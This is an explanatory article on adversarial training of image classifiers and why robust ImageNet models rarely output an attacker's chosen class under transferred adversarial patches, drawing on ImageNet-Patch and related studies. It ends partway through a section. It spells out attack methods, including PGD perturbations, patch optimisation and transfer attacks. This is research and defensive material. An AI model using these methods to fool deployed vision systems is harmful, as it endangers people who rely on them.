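# Why adversarially trained image classifiers resist targeted patch attacks, and what their class representations look like

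## Image classifiers, adversarial training and patch attacks

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An attacker who can compute how the network's output depends on each pixel can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, yet the network outputs a wrong class, often with high confidence. The most widely studied remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer generates such altered pictures throughout training and adjusts the network to classify them correctly.

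Attackers can also use an adversarial patch, a clearly visible block of pixels or printed sticker in one part of the picture that changes the network's output. Adversarial training usually doesn't include patches. Networks with this training are called robust models, and those without it are called ordinary models. The term "robust" implies resistance only to the small changes covered in training. Robust models do make mistakes when a patch appears, but in published tests they almost never output the class the attacker chose.

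### From pixels to a prediction

The usual test bed is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in a recognition contest that began in 2010 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The contest's classification task has 1,281,167 training images and 1,000 classes, including golden retriever, container ship, banana and toaster. Networks commonly take each photograph as a square of 224×224 pixels with red, green and blue values for each pixel, so a picture x is a list of 150,528 numbers.

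Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out what happens next. The network's layers turn the list into one number per class, the class score or logit, written Zᵢ(x) for class i. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives 1,000 positive numbers that add up to one and that people read as probabilities. The prediction is the class with the largest. Since softmax never changes the order of the classes, the scores already settle the matter, and the useful quantity is the logit margin of a class t:

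margin of t = Zₜ(x) − (the highest Zᵢ(x) among all other classes i)

The classifier predicts a class exactly when that class's margin is positive. Suppose a photograph of a banana scores 9 for "banana", 5 for "toaster" and less than 5 for everything else. The margin of "banana" is 4, that of "toaster" is −4, and softmax makes "banana" e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as "toaster". To get the answer "toaster", an attacker has to close that gap of 4 and keep the other 998 classes below "toaster". If any error will do, the attacker needs only one of the 999 wrong classes to score higher than "banana".

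Attacks also work better when they use scores instead of probabilities. Carlini and Wagner attacked a network that classifies handwritten digits, trying to make it output a randomly chosen wrong digit. Shrinking the gap in scores worked in all 1,000 test cases, while shrinking the same gap in probabilities worked in 44% to 74% of them, depending on how the attack kept pixel values within the valid range. Softmax flattens out when a network is confident, so a small change in the picture hardly changes the probabilities, and the attacker gets little information about which changes help.

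### Changes with a size limit

To study invisible changes to an image, researchers need a rule for what counts as small. They write the altered image as x + δ, where δ is the perturbation, and limit the norm of δ, a single number that measures its size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Carlini and Wagner also use L0, which counts how many pixels change, regardless of how much. They add that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly.

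The most common cap on ImageNet is ε = 4/255 under L∞. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, so a cap of 4/255 lets each stored value change by up to 4 in either direction. A pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200 can end up with red from 116 to 124, green from 60 to 68 and blue from 196 to 204. Every other pixel can change by as much at the same time.

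An L2 cap limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an image's colour values. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained networks with L2 caps from 0.01 to 5. With a cap of 3, an attacker could change nine colour values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, or change all 150,528 values by about 2/255 each.

### One step of adversarial training

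Adversarial training took its current form in 2017, when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), wrote it as one optimisation inside another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ is the network's weights, x is a training picture with correct label y, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. S is the set of permitted perturbations δ, for instance all those with no entry beyond ±4/255. The attacker solves the inner problem of finding the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, while the developer solves the outer problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

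Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the solution in a few steps, and *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) gives the procedure line by line. The example below applies the settings Salman and colleagues used on ImageNet (ε = 4/255, with three steps of two thirds of ε each) to a single red value of 120 in a training photograph of a banana.

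The procedure starts from the unchanged picture (or from a random point within the cap) and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to all 150,528 values. It keeps only the sign, which shows whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss. If a higher red value raises the loss, the value goes up by a full step, to about 122.7, and every other value in the picture moves by the same amount in its own direction. The procedure then recomputes the gradient. A second step up would bring the red value to 125.3, past the limit, so the procedure cuts it back to 124, which is called "projection". By the third step the rest of the picture has changed too, and the sign for this value may have flipped, in which case it ends at about 121.3. The developer then computes the loss on the finished picture, still with the label "banana", and adjusts the network's weights for the first time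 to lower that loss. The next photograph gets a new attack, computed against the slightly changed network.

Keeping only the sign of the gradient suits the L∞ cap, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. If the loss were a linear function of the image, the best attack would change every value by the maximum allowed.

Wong and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with N attack steps takes roughly N times as much computation as ordinary training. They also offer a shortcut, which is to take a single large attack step from a random starting point. They used it to train a robust ImageNet network in 12 hours.

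Mądry and colleagues tested whether a few gradient steps come close to finding the worst case, using small pictures from the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. For five examples from each, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points, and the final losses fell in a narrow band with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiments support this but don't prove it, though adversarial training with PGD has outlasted many defences that looked good when published but soon fell to stronger attacks.

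On ImageNet, adversarial training makes robust accuracy (the share of attacked pictures a model gets right) much higher and clean accuracy (the share of unmodified pictures it gets right) much lower. *Robustness (Python Library)* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) reports both for a ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized network. With ordinary training, its clean accuracy is 76.13% and its robust accuracy at 4/255 is 0.04%. With adversarial training, the figures are 62.42% and 33.58%. Later networks do better on both measures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) finds that the 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, average 73.12% clean accuracy, still 8.5 points below ordinary networks of the same design, and 46.69% robust accuracy. The training method has changed little. The four models chosen for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik,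 Sipper and colleagues, 2026) still use three PGD steps at 4/255, and the best of them, a large network called Swin-L, reaches 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy.

### How an attacker makes a patch

A norm-bounded attack adds something to the picture. A patch attack replaces part of it. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, write the operation as

x⊕δ = (1−μ)⊙x + μ⊙δ

where δ is now the patch and μ is a mask of the same size as the picture, with ones where the patch goes and zeros everywhere else. The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Outside the patch, a red value of 120 stays 120. Inside, the formula multiplies the old value by zero and puts the patch's value in its place, which can be anything from 0 to 255. Since the formula contains only products and sums, an attacker can trace the gradient of a class score back through it to each pixel of the patch.

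The founding work on patches of this kind is *Adversarial Patch* (2017), by Brown, Mané and colleagues at Google. They wanted a sticker that anyone could print and lay down in any scene, with no knowledge of what else the camera would see. Their objective was

p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

in which ŷ is the class the attacker wants, and A pastes the patch p into picture x at location l after a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of size. E is the average over random pictures, locations and transformations. Each training step samples some of these, pastes the patch in accordingly, and changes the patch's pixels so that the log-probability of ŷ rises on average. A patch that worked only in the top left corner of one kitchen photograph would do badly by this measure.

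*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced averaging over transformations and used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different angles. The turtle still looked like a turtle to people, whereas Brown and colleagues let their patch look like anything.

In the best-known demonstration from "Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al., 2017), VGG16, an ordinary ImageNet network, classifies a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a small round sticker next to the banana, the output becomes "toaster" at 99%. For the systematic tests, Brown et al. pasted patches at random places into 400 test pictures for each patch size. An ordinary picture of a toaster, used as a control, was far less effective at changing the output than the optimised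 patch at the same size. They believe the patch works because ImageNet training demands one label per photograph even when the photograph shows several things, so the network learns to pick out whatever is most salient, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They did not run an experiment to isolate this effect.

### Targets, scope and access

Reports of attack success are easy to misread, because attacks differ in three independent ways.

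A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the class the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. For the banana, a targeted attack must bring the margin of "toaster" above zero, but an untargeted one need only bring the margin of "banana" below zero. Every targeted success is therefore an error, but most errors need not be targeted successes. For this reason, Pintor and colleagues report both robust accuracy and targeted success rate for each model. If a model is shown 100 pictures with a toaster patch, gets 40 right, calls 2 "toaster" and assigns the remaining 58 to various other classes, all wrong, its robust accuracy is a poor 40%. The targeted success rate is only 2%, so a reader who saw just one of these figures would misjudge the other.

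The second difference is whether the attacker optimises a patch for one photograph or makes a universal patch, which has to work on many photographs it was not optimised for. Universal patches are much harder to make. Brown and colleagues point to an earlier untargeted attack, fitted to each picture separately, that caused errors on most CIFAR-10 pictures by changing one pixel out of 1,024. Their own universal, targeted patches had to cover a far larger share of the image.

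Third, attacks differ in the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the gradients of the model under test. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises on other models and then applies the result to the model under test. Brown and colleagues ran a white-box attack by optimising patches on five networks together and testing on the same five, and a transfer attack by optimising on four and testing on the fifth. The toaster sticker was a white-box attack, since VGG16, the network it was tested on, was among the five. The sticker also worked on a commercial phone app whose network they had not used, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

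Attacks on a robust model can be much weaker when the attacker lacks access to that model. In CIFAR-10 tests by Mądry and colleagues, an adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly and 50.0% under a seven-step white-box attack. Accuracy was 64.2% when they ran the same attack on a separately trained robust copy and transferred the pictures, and 86.0% when they used an ordinary copy instead. These attacks made invisible changes rather than adding patches, but a low success rate for any attack made on ordinary models may partly reflect the lack of access to the robust model.

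Each step of adversarial training uses an untargeted attack, computed for a single image with white-box access to the model. The toaster sticker is also a white-box attack, but it is targeted and universal, meaning that the same sticker is used across many images. The patches of Pintor and colleagues are also targeted and universal, but they are optimized on other models and then transferred to the robust ones.

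### Why the training carries no guarantee against patches

Mądry and colleagues state that if the loss is small for every perturbation in S, then no perturbation in S can cause an error. This guarantee does not cover perturbations outside S. For the pixel in the example above, training at 4/255 covers red values from 116 to 124, but a patch can set the value to 0 or 255. A patch changes few values, but there is no limit on how much it changes each one, so the patched picture lies outside S however small the patch is.

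Accuracy falls even against the same kind of change once it exceeds the cap used in training. The robust ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues, trained at 4/255, is 33.58% accurate at that strength, 13.13% at 8/255 and 1.53% at 16/255. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested 32 attacks of five types on models trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and found that robustness to one type can fail to carry over to another and sometimes reduces robustness to it.

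Raising the L∞ cap enough to include patches would also allow changes that erase the whole picture. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change every value by more than half the scale can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could identify. A patch leaves most of the picture intact, so a person can still recognize the original object. An L∞ cap can't capture this difference because it limits how far each value moves, regardless of how many values change. Accuracy also suffers at much smaller caps. The ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues trained at 8/255 has only 47.91% accuracy on clean pictures.

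Brown and colleagues argued in 2017 that attackers might prefer large, visible changes, especially against a model built to resist small ones, and that defences against small perturbations might fail against larger ones. They did not test this prediction, as all five of their networks were ordinary models without such defences.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) trained face-recognition networks with PGD and attacked them by changing the pixels of a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered 6.5% of the picture. Against strong attacks, the most resistant network was less than 40% accurate, and it had already lost about 20 points of accuracy on clean faces. With stickers on stop signs, most of the adversarially trained networks did at best marginally better than the original one. The same networks held up much better against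 the norm-bounded attacks they had trained on, so Wu and colleagues attribute the weakness to the mismatch between the two kinds of attack rather than to a failure of the training itself. Both of their attacks were untargeted, so the results show that visible changes can make such models wrong, but not whether an attacker could also choose the wrong answer.

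## The ImageNet-Patch result: patches cause errors but rarely the chosen class

The finding that patches make robust models err without producing the attacker's class comes mainly from a dataset called ImageNet-Patch. Pintor and colleagues released the first version of their paper in March 2022 and published an expanded one in *Pattern Recognition* in 2023. Testing how patches affect a classifier normally means optimising new ones against it, which takes a lot of computation and careful tuning. To avoid this, Pintor and colleagues made ten patches once and pasted them into a fixed set of photographs, so anyone can test a new model by running it on those images.

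### Ten patches, 50,000 pictures

Each patch is 50×50 pixels, about 5% of a 224×224 image. The ten target classes are soap dispenser, cornet, plate, banana, cup, typewriter keyboard, electric guitar, hair spray, sock and cellular telephone.

Pintor and colleagues used Brown and colleagues' method to optimise each patch on three ordinary networks at once (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet). For each target they took 20 photographs from 20 other classes and ran 5,000 rounds of adjustments, with random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and random shifts of up to 68 pixels from the centre along each axis. Brown and colleagues also varied the patch size during optimisation, but Pintor and colleagues kept it fixed.

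Pintor and colleagues tested the ten patches by pasting them, again with random shifts and rotations, into 5,000 photographs not used in the optimisation. RobustBench uses the same 5,000 for norm-bounded attacks, so a model's results on both kinds of attack come from the same photographs. They ran 127 networks on the resulting 50,000 pictures and reported exact figures for 15, including the three they had used to make the patches.

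### Three measures

Write top_k(x, c) = 1 if class c is among the k highest-scoring classes for picture x, and 0 if it is not. Let y be the correct class, t the patch's target and x′ the picture with the patch in it. The three measures are then

C_k = average of top_k(x, y)

R_k = average of top_k(x′, y)

S_k = average of top_k(x′, t)

and Pintor and colleagues report each for k = 1, 5 and 10. C₁ is clean accuracy, R₁ is accuracy on patched pictures, and S₁ is the targeted success rate.

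Suppose a photograph of a golden retriever has the banana patch on it, and a model ranks "golden retriever" first, "tennis ball" second and "banana" third. The photograph counts towards R₁ because the top class is correct, and towards S₅ because "banana" is in the top five. It doesn't count towards S₁ because "banana" isn't first. A high S₅ with a low S₁ means the patch often puts its target class in the top five but rarely in first place.

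The sample code that Pintor and colleagues released with the dataset in May 2022 calculates the success rate as the number of pictures classified as the target divided by the total number of pictures. The total includes pictures the model would misclassify even without the patch and pictures that really show the target.

### Robust models against ordinary ones

The three robust models with exact figures are the ResNet-50s of Engstrom et al., Salman et al. and Wong et al., all taken from RobustBench. The three ordinary models compared with them are GoogLeNet, MobileNet and Inception v3, none of which was used to make the patches.

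| Model | Clean accuracy (C₁) | Accuracy with patch (R₁) | Points lost | Target ranked first (S₁) | Target in top 5 (S₅) | Target in top 10 (S₁₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom, robust | 62.5% | 49.5% | 13.0 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Salman, robust | 64.1% | 48.6% | 15.5 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Wong, robust | 53.5% | 38.5% | 15.0 | 0.3% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| GoogLeNet, ordinary | 69.7% | 46.9% | 22.8 | 9.0% | 32.6% | 48.2% |
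| MobileNet, ordinary | 73.7% | 54.1% | 19.6 | 1.7% | 8.3% | 14.1% |
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 41.2% | 28.4 | 10.6% | 31.7% | 42.6% |

The robust models predict the attacker's chosen class for 0.3% to 0.5% of pictures, compared with 1.7% to 10.6% for the ordinary models. Over the whole dataset, 0.3% is about 150 pictures and Inception's 10.6% is about 5,300.

The difference in accuracy loss is much smaller. Robust models lose 13.0 to 15.5 points and ordinary models 19.6 to 28.4, but the robust models also start with lower accuracy. As a share of clean accuracy, the losses are 21% to 28% for the robust models and 27% to 41% for the ordinary ones. These ranges overlap because the network of Wong and colleagues loses a slightly larger share than MobileNet does. Pintor and colleagues describe the drop as similar in the two groups.

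A general weakness in the patches can't explain the low targeted success rates. On the three networks used to make them, the same patches reach targeted success rates of 25.6% (AlexNet), 43.1% (ResNet18) and 61.0% (SqueezeNet). SqueezeNet also ranks the target class in its top ten for 92.6% of pictures.

### What share of the new errors hits the target

Dividing the targeted success rate by the points of accuracy lost roughly measures how much control the attacker has over the errors the patch causes. For Salman and colleagues' robust network, that is 0.3 out of 15.5 points, or about 2%. For Inception, it is 10.6 out of 28.4, or about 37%. The figure for the other two robust models is about 2% (Wong) and 4% (Engstrom). For GoogLeNet it is about 39%, and for MobileNet about 9%.

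These are approximations. The loss of accuracy is a net figure, so it understates the number of new errors if the patch also corrects some wrong answers. Some of the pictures classified as "banana" with the patch were already misclassified without it, and a few may really show a banana. The published figures are also rounded, so 0.3% can mean anything between 0.25% and 0.35%.

As a check, the target class accounts for 0.6% of all errors on patched images, old and new, in Salman and colleagues' network (0.3 of 51.4 percentage points) and 18% in Inception (10.6 of 58.8). These percentages differ a lot from those in the first calculation, but on either calculation an error by Inception is at least 19 times as likely to be the attacker's target as an error by Salman and colleagues' network.

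### Comparison with chance

A model that ranked the 1,000 classes at random would put the target first in 0.1% of pictures, in the top five in 0.5% and in the top ten in 1%. If the pictures are spread evenly over the classes, a model that made no mistakes would also score about 0.1% on S₁, because one picture in a thousand would show the target.

The robust models exceed all three chance rates by a factor that hardly changes with k: 3 to 5 for first place, 3.4 to 5.2 for the top five and 3.4 to 5.1 for the top ten. So the patch probably still raises its target's rank slightly, even in robust models, but the target stays outside the top ten in about 95% to 97% of pictures. Inception's rates are 106, 63 and 43 times chance, so relative to chance the patch's effect on Inception is strongest at first place, which is where the attacker needs it.

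Random ranking is a crude baseline, though. Cups and plates appear in many indoor photographs, and a classifier may well rank them in its top ten without a patch. Pintor and colleagues don't report how often the ten target classes reach the top ranks in unpatched pictures, so some of the excess over chance may not be due to the patch. The three success rates can also understate a patch's effect. If a patch lifts "sock" from 800th place to 20th, none of them changes.

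### Low targeted rates without adversarial training

Networks can have a low S₁ without adversarial training. MobileNet scores 1.7%, and a network trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains scores 0.8%, close to the 0.5% of Engstrom and colleagues' robust model. It would therefore be hard to argue from S₁ alone that adversarial training does anything special.

These models differ from the robust ones in the other columns. The large-data network loses only 6.4 points of accuracy (from 83.8% to 77.4%), so its 0.8% is about an eighth of its new errors, compared with a fiftieth for Salman and colleagues' network. It ranks the target in its top ten for 12.5% of pictures, and MobileNet does so for 14.1%, while no robust model exceeds 5.1%. The large-data network resists the attack mainly by making few mistakes, whereas the robust models make many but seldom rank the target near the top.

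A later test supports this reading. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) ran the same ten patches on ten ImageNet classifiers, none of them adversarially trained. They used a different set of 5,000 pictures, on which most networks do better even without patches, so their figures aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones. For the networks that appear in both studies, the targeted rates are still close: 46.1% against 43.1% for ResNet18, 58.0% against 61.0% for SqueezeNet and 10.9% against 9.0% for GoogLeNet.

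Two of the classifiers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, are transformers, a newer design that cuts the picture into tiles and combines information across them. Their targeted success rates are 0.71% and 0.67%, nearly as low as a robust model's. But the patches lower their accuracy by only 2.4 and 2.0 points, so roughly 30% of their new errors are predictions of the target class, about the same as in GoogLeNet. This ratio is unreliable because the rates are so low that a handful of pictures that really show the target could change it noticeably.

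In the original comparison, all three robust models with exact figures are ResNet-50s and none of the ordinary models is, so the difference could in principle come from the network design. Kumar and Agarwal also tested an ordinary ResNet-50. Its targeted success rate is 7.0% and its accuracy falls by 21.9 points, so roughly a third of its new errors land on the target class. For the robust ResNet-50s, that share is 2% to 4%. The network design doesn't explain this gap, and the test pictures, which also differ, are unlikely to explain one so large.

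Kumar and Agarwal mainly studied patched pictures that are also noisy, as a photograph taken in poor light might be. Moderate random noise raised the ordinary ResNet-50's targeted success rate from 7.0% to 28–30%, depending on the type of noise. It raised ViT-B/16's rate from 0.7% to 4–6%, and Swin-Tiny's to 9–11%. A low targeted success rate on clean photographs can therefore rise when noise is added. They tested no robust models, so whether noise has the same effect on those is an open question.

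### Errors that any square would cause

A patch hides part of the image, so Pintor and colleagues repeated the 127-model test with patches of random pixels to see how much of the damage comes from the optimised pattern. Random patches also lower accuracy, and a model's accuracy with them is close to a linear function of its clean accuracy. The relationship is looser with optimised patches, and the robust models keep more of their accuracy than their clean score would suggest. Pintor and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps somewhat against patches, though less than against the perturbations it was designed for.

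A patch that covers a dog's face can cause an error, but that error has no reason to be the target class, such as "banana". If most of the 13 to 15.5 points that robust models lose came from covering the object, the patch's pattern would have almost no effect, and a blank square would do about as much damage. Pintor and colleagues plot the random-patch results but don't give exact values for each model, so their paper doesn't settle how much of the loss comes from covering the object and how much from the pattern.

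Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) provide some evidence on this point in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*. They pasted three of the ten patches, without rotation, into ImageNet validation pictures and counted how often each model misclassified a picture it had classified correctly without the patch. Their models included an ordinary ResNet-50 and the robust one of Wong and colleagues. The table gives the error rates for randomly placed patches at full size and at half the side length.

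| Patch | Ordinary, 50×50 | Robust, 50×50 | Ordinary, 25×25 | Robust, 25×25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 39% | 36% | 19% | 11% |
| Electric guitar | 32% | 24% | 19% | 9% |
| Typewriter keyboard | 33% | 21% | 18% | 10% |

The robust network's three full-size rates average 27%, close to the 28% of its clean accuracy that it lost in the original test. The plate patch causes errors in 36% of pictures and the keyboard patch in 21%. All three patches cover the same area and land at random, so their rates should be nearly equal if they caused errors only by covering part of the picture. The content of the patch therefore affects the robust network too. We can't tell from these numbers whether the optimisation causes the difference or one patch is just more conspicuous than another.

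A patch's position also affects how often it causes errors. Kimhi and colleagues used a separate network that outlines objects to place each patch where it covered as much of the object as possible, which raised the error rates on the robust network to 39%, 30% and 26%. With the ordinary ResNet-50, they tried positions at every second pixel. The plate patch caused an error in at least one position for 84% of the pictures, and the guitar patch did so for 94%. An attacker who can choose the position can therefore cause errors far more often than the random placement in ImageNet-Patch suggests, at least against an ordinary model. Kimhi and colleagues confirmed that these patches cause errors in a robust model, but they report no targeted success rates for any network, so their results don't show whether the errors miss the target.

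### Printed patches

The journal version adds a small test with real objects. Pintor and colleagues printed the ten patches and photographed each in three positions on or beside a joystick, a sandal and a lemon, taking 90 photographs in total. The robust models predicted the target class in 2.2% to 4.4% of the photographs. For the ordinary models, the rate was 2.2% for MobileNet, 6.7% for GoogLeNet and 15.6% for Inception. They say these results agree with the digital ones and describe the patches as having little or no effect on the robust models.

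The three robust models assigned the patch's chosen class to two, three and four of the 90 photographs, compared with two for MobileNet and six for GoogLeNet. The photographs repeat the same three objects and ten patches, so they aren't independent samples. Even if they were, four out of 90 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 11%, a range that includes GoogLeNet's result. Of the three ordinary models, only Inception, with 14, clearly differs from the robust ones.

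The phrase "little or no effect" is also accurate only for the targeted rate. Accuracy fell from 31.1% to 7.8% in Wong and colleagues' network and from 43.3% to 21.1% in Salman and colleagues'. The target class was among the robust models' top ten predictions in 17% to 18% of photographs, several times as often as in the digital test, but the test used so few objects that this may be a peculiarity of the scenes. The test shows that a printed patch can make a robust model wrong, but it is too small to confirm that the wrong answer is almost never the attacker's target class.

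### How far the conclusion reaches

Pintor and colleagues worded their conclusion about robust models differently in the two versions of their paper. In the first version, patches affect these models "in terms of untargeted misclassifications, but not by targeted ones", which reads as though targeted patches could not work on robust models in general. In the journal version, the models' predictions are "still wrong, but they do not coincide with the target class". This wording is safer because it is closer to a description of what happened in this test, but it is still a little too strong if taken literally. Robust models still classify 38.5% to 49.5% of the patched pictures correctly, and up to a few hundred predictions per model do match the target.

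Neither version includes an experiment on why the patches rarely produce the target class. Pintor and colleagues conclude more generally that developers have tailored defences too closely to one kind of attack, and that a model should be called robust only if it withstands several kinds. They recommend their dataset as a quick first check of this.

The patches in ImageNet-Patch cover only ten of the 1,000 classes and come from a single attack method. More importantly, ImageNet-Patch calls its evaluation approximate because it uses transferred patches, and notes that attacking the tested model directly would give a more accurate answer. This matters more for the robust models than for GoogLeNet or Inception, because the three networks used to make the patches were not adversarially trained. The 0.3% to 0.5% figure therefore comes from ten patches made without access to a robust model, and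 it sets no upper limit on what an attacker with a robust model's gradients could achieve.

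## Why patches made on ordinary models lose their target on robust ones

Pintor and colleagues made their patches without a robust network. The patches may therefore consist of patterns that raise the target's score in ordinary networks but have little effect on robust ones, which could explain the missing target class. If so, a robust network would respond to the banana patch much as it does to any other colourful square.

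### Robust and non-robust features

The distinction behind this explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture is, scaled so that it averages 0 with a variance of 1. In their simplest setting there are two classes, and the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if

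average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

which means that f tends to be high for one class and low for the other. A useful feature is also robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture:

average of [ min over δ in Δ(x) of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted perturbations. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust.

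Suppose the classes are cat (y = +1) and dog (y = −1), and a network can use two features. Ear shape has an average y·f of 0.5, where f is the feature's value. An attacker within the cap can lower that average only to 0.3, so ear shape is robust. Fine fur texture has an average of 0.8, but the attacker can lower it to −0.7, where it indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards accuracy only on unmodified pictures, so the network relies mainly on fur texture. Adversarial training penalises the errors that altered fur texture causes, so the network relies mostly on ear shape.

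The definition depends on which changes are permitted, and a patch can contain any pattern, including a small photograph of a banana, so an attacker can use robust features too. The explanation therefore applies to patches only if optimising on ordinary networks fills the patch mainly with patterns that robust networks don't use. It might not be enough for robust networks to respond more weakly to those patterns, because a patch can change a colour value by up to 64 times the usual cap of 4/255.

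### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features help to classify ordinary pictures. They chose a new class for each training picture, perturbed the picture slightly so that an ordinary network output that class, and relabelled the picture to match. A person would see a cat labelled "ship" and a truck labelled "frog". The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unmodified pictures with correct labels.

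With randomly chosen new classes, the new network was 63.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 87.9% accurate on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. Networks trained on the original data reached 95.3% and 96.6%. The new network's training labels matched the visible objects only by chance, so it must have learned mostly from the perturbations.

One objection is that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis in which Gabriel Goh found that such leakage can account for a small amount of accuracy. A second version of the experiment guards against this by swapping labels in a fixed way, so that every cat image is labeled "dog", for example. A network that learned from the visible animal would then call real cats "dog" and score below chance. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the nine ImageNet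 classes.

They also trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures to study transfer. The designs that learned most from the pictures were also the most easily fooled by attacks made on the original network. This fits the idea that an attack transfers when both networks use the same non-robust features.

Some attacks work differently. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures, and these examples don't transfer to other networks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one set of weights. The patches in ImageNet-Patch can't consist only of such bugs, since they also steer ordinary networks that weren't used to make them.

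### Small parts of meaningful patterns

Ilyas and colleagues don't say what non-robust features look like in a picture. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many are small parts of patterns people would recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They call these features entangled with robust ones, which respond to the larger pattern, such as the whole dog. Alternatively, non-robust features could be statistical artefacts of the dataset, unrelated to the visible animal.

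To tell these apart, they trained networks on relabelled pictures like those of Ilyas and colleagues, so that the networks learned mainly non-robust features. They then tested the networks on pictures rebuilt to contain only what a robust network responds to. Accuracy was 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 24% to 31% on nine ImageNet classes, where chance is 11%. It should have been at chance if non-robust features were all unrelated artefacts.

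With the fixed swap of labels, which rules out leakage, the result held up well on ImageNet (22% to 24%) but fell to between 11% and 14% on CIFAR-10. These figures are lower bounds, because any robust feature the network learns from the swapped data pulls it towards a wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows that some non-robust features are parts of meaningful patterns, but not that most are, and it doesn't rule out that others are artefacts.

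Entanglement would explain why a patch steers some ordinary networks more than others. Many small details predict "dog", and two ordinary networks may rely on different ones. A patch full of nose texture would raise the "dog" score a lot in a network that relies on that texture and less in one that relies on other details. It might hardly raise the score at all in a robust network, which needs something closer to the whole animal.

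Springer and colleagues also found that ordinary networks have more in common with slightly robust networks than with each other. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from the features of another ordinary ResNet-50. It classified 79.9% correctly when the features came from a network trained with a small L2 cap of 1/16, and 56.3% when the cap was 1.

### Why a target is harder to transfer than an error

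Suppose an attacker optimises a perturbation δ on network F and then tries it on network G. For a small δ, the change in G's margin for the target class t is roughly

δ · (gradient of G's margin for t)

The attacker chooses δ using the gradient of the ordinary model F, so δ works on the robust model G only to the extent that the two models' gradients point the same way. The same changes to the image must raise the target class in both models. An untargeted attack needs much less similarity between them, because anything that weakens G's evidence for the correct class helps, whichever class replaces it. A patch is too large a change for the linear approximation to be accurate, but a targeted patch depends on the same similarity.

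*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reported that target labels rarely transfer between models, and that larger perturbations didn't help. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that targeted attacks still transferred poorly. They made attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, with perturbations capped at 16/255, and tested them on three ordinary networks of other designs. Targeted PGD produced the chosen class in 99.4% of pictures on the ResNet-50 and in none on the other three. The best of the seven attacks caused errors in 71.9% of pictures when untargeted, but produced the chosen class in only 11.7% when targeted.

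A low targeted success rate is normal for a transfer attack, even between ordinary models. But the rates on robust models are much lower than those on GoogLeNet and Inception under the same patches, and this difference needs explaining.

### Slightly robust source models

If the source network determines which features an attack uses, changing the source should change how well a target transfers. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this with the ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues had trained at different L2 caps. A perturbation at an L2 cap of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224×224 picture, changes each colour value by only about a fifteenth of one step on the 0–255 scale.

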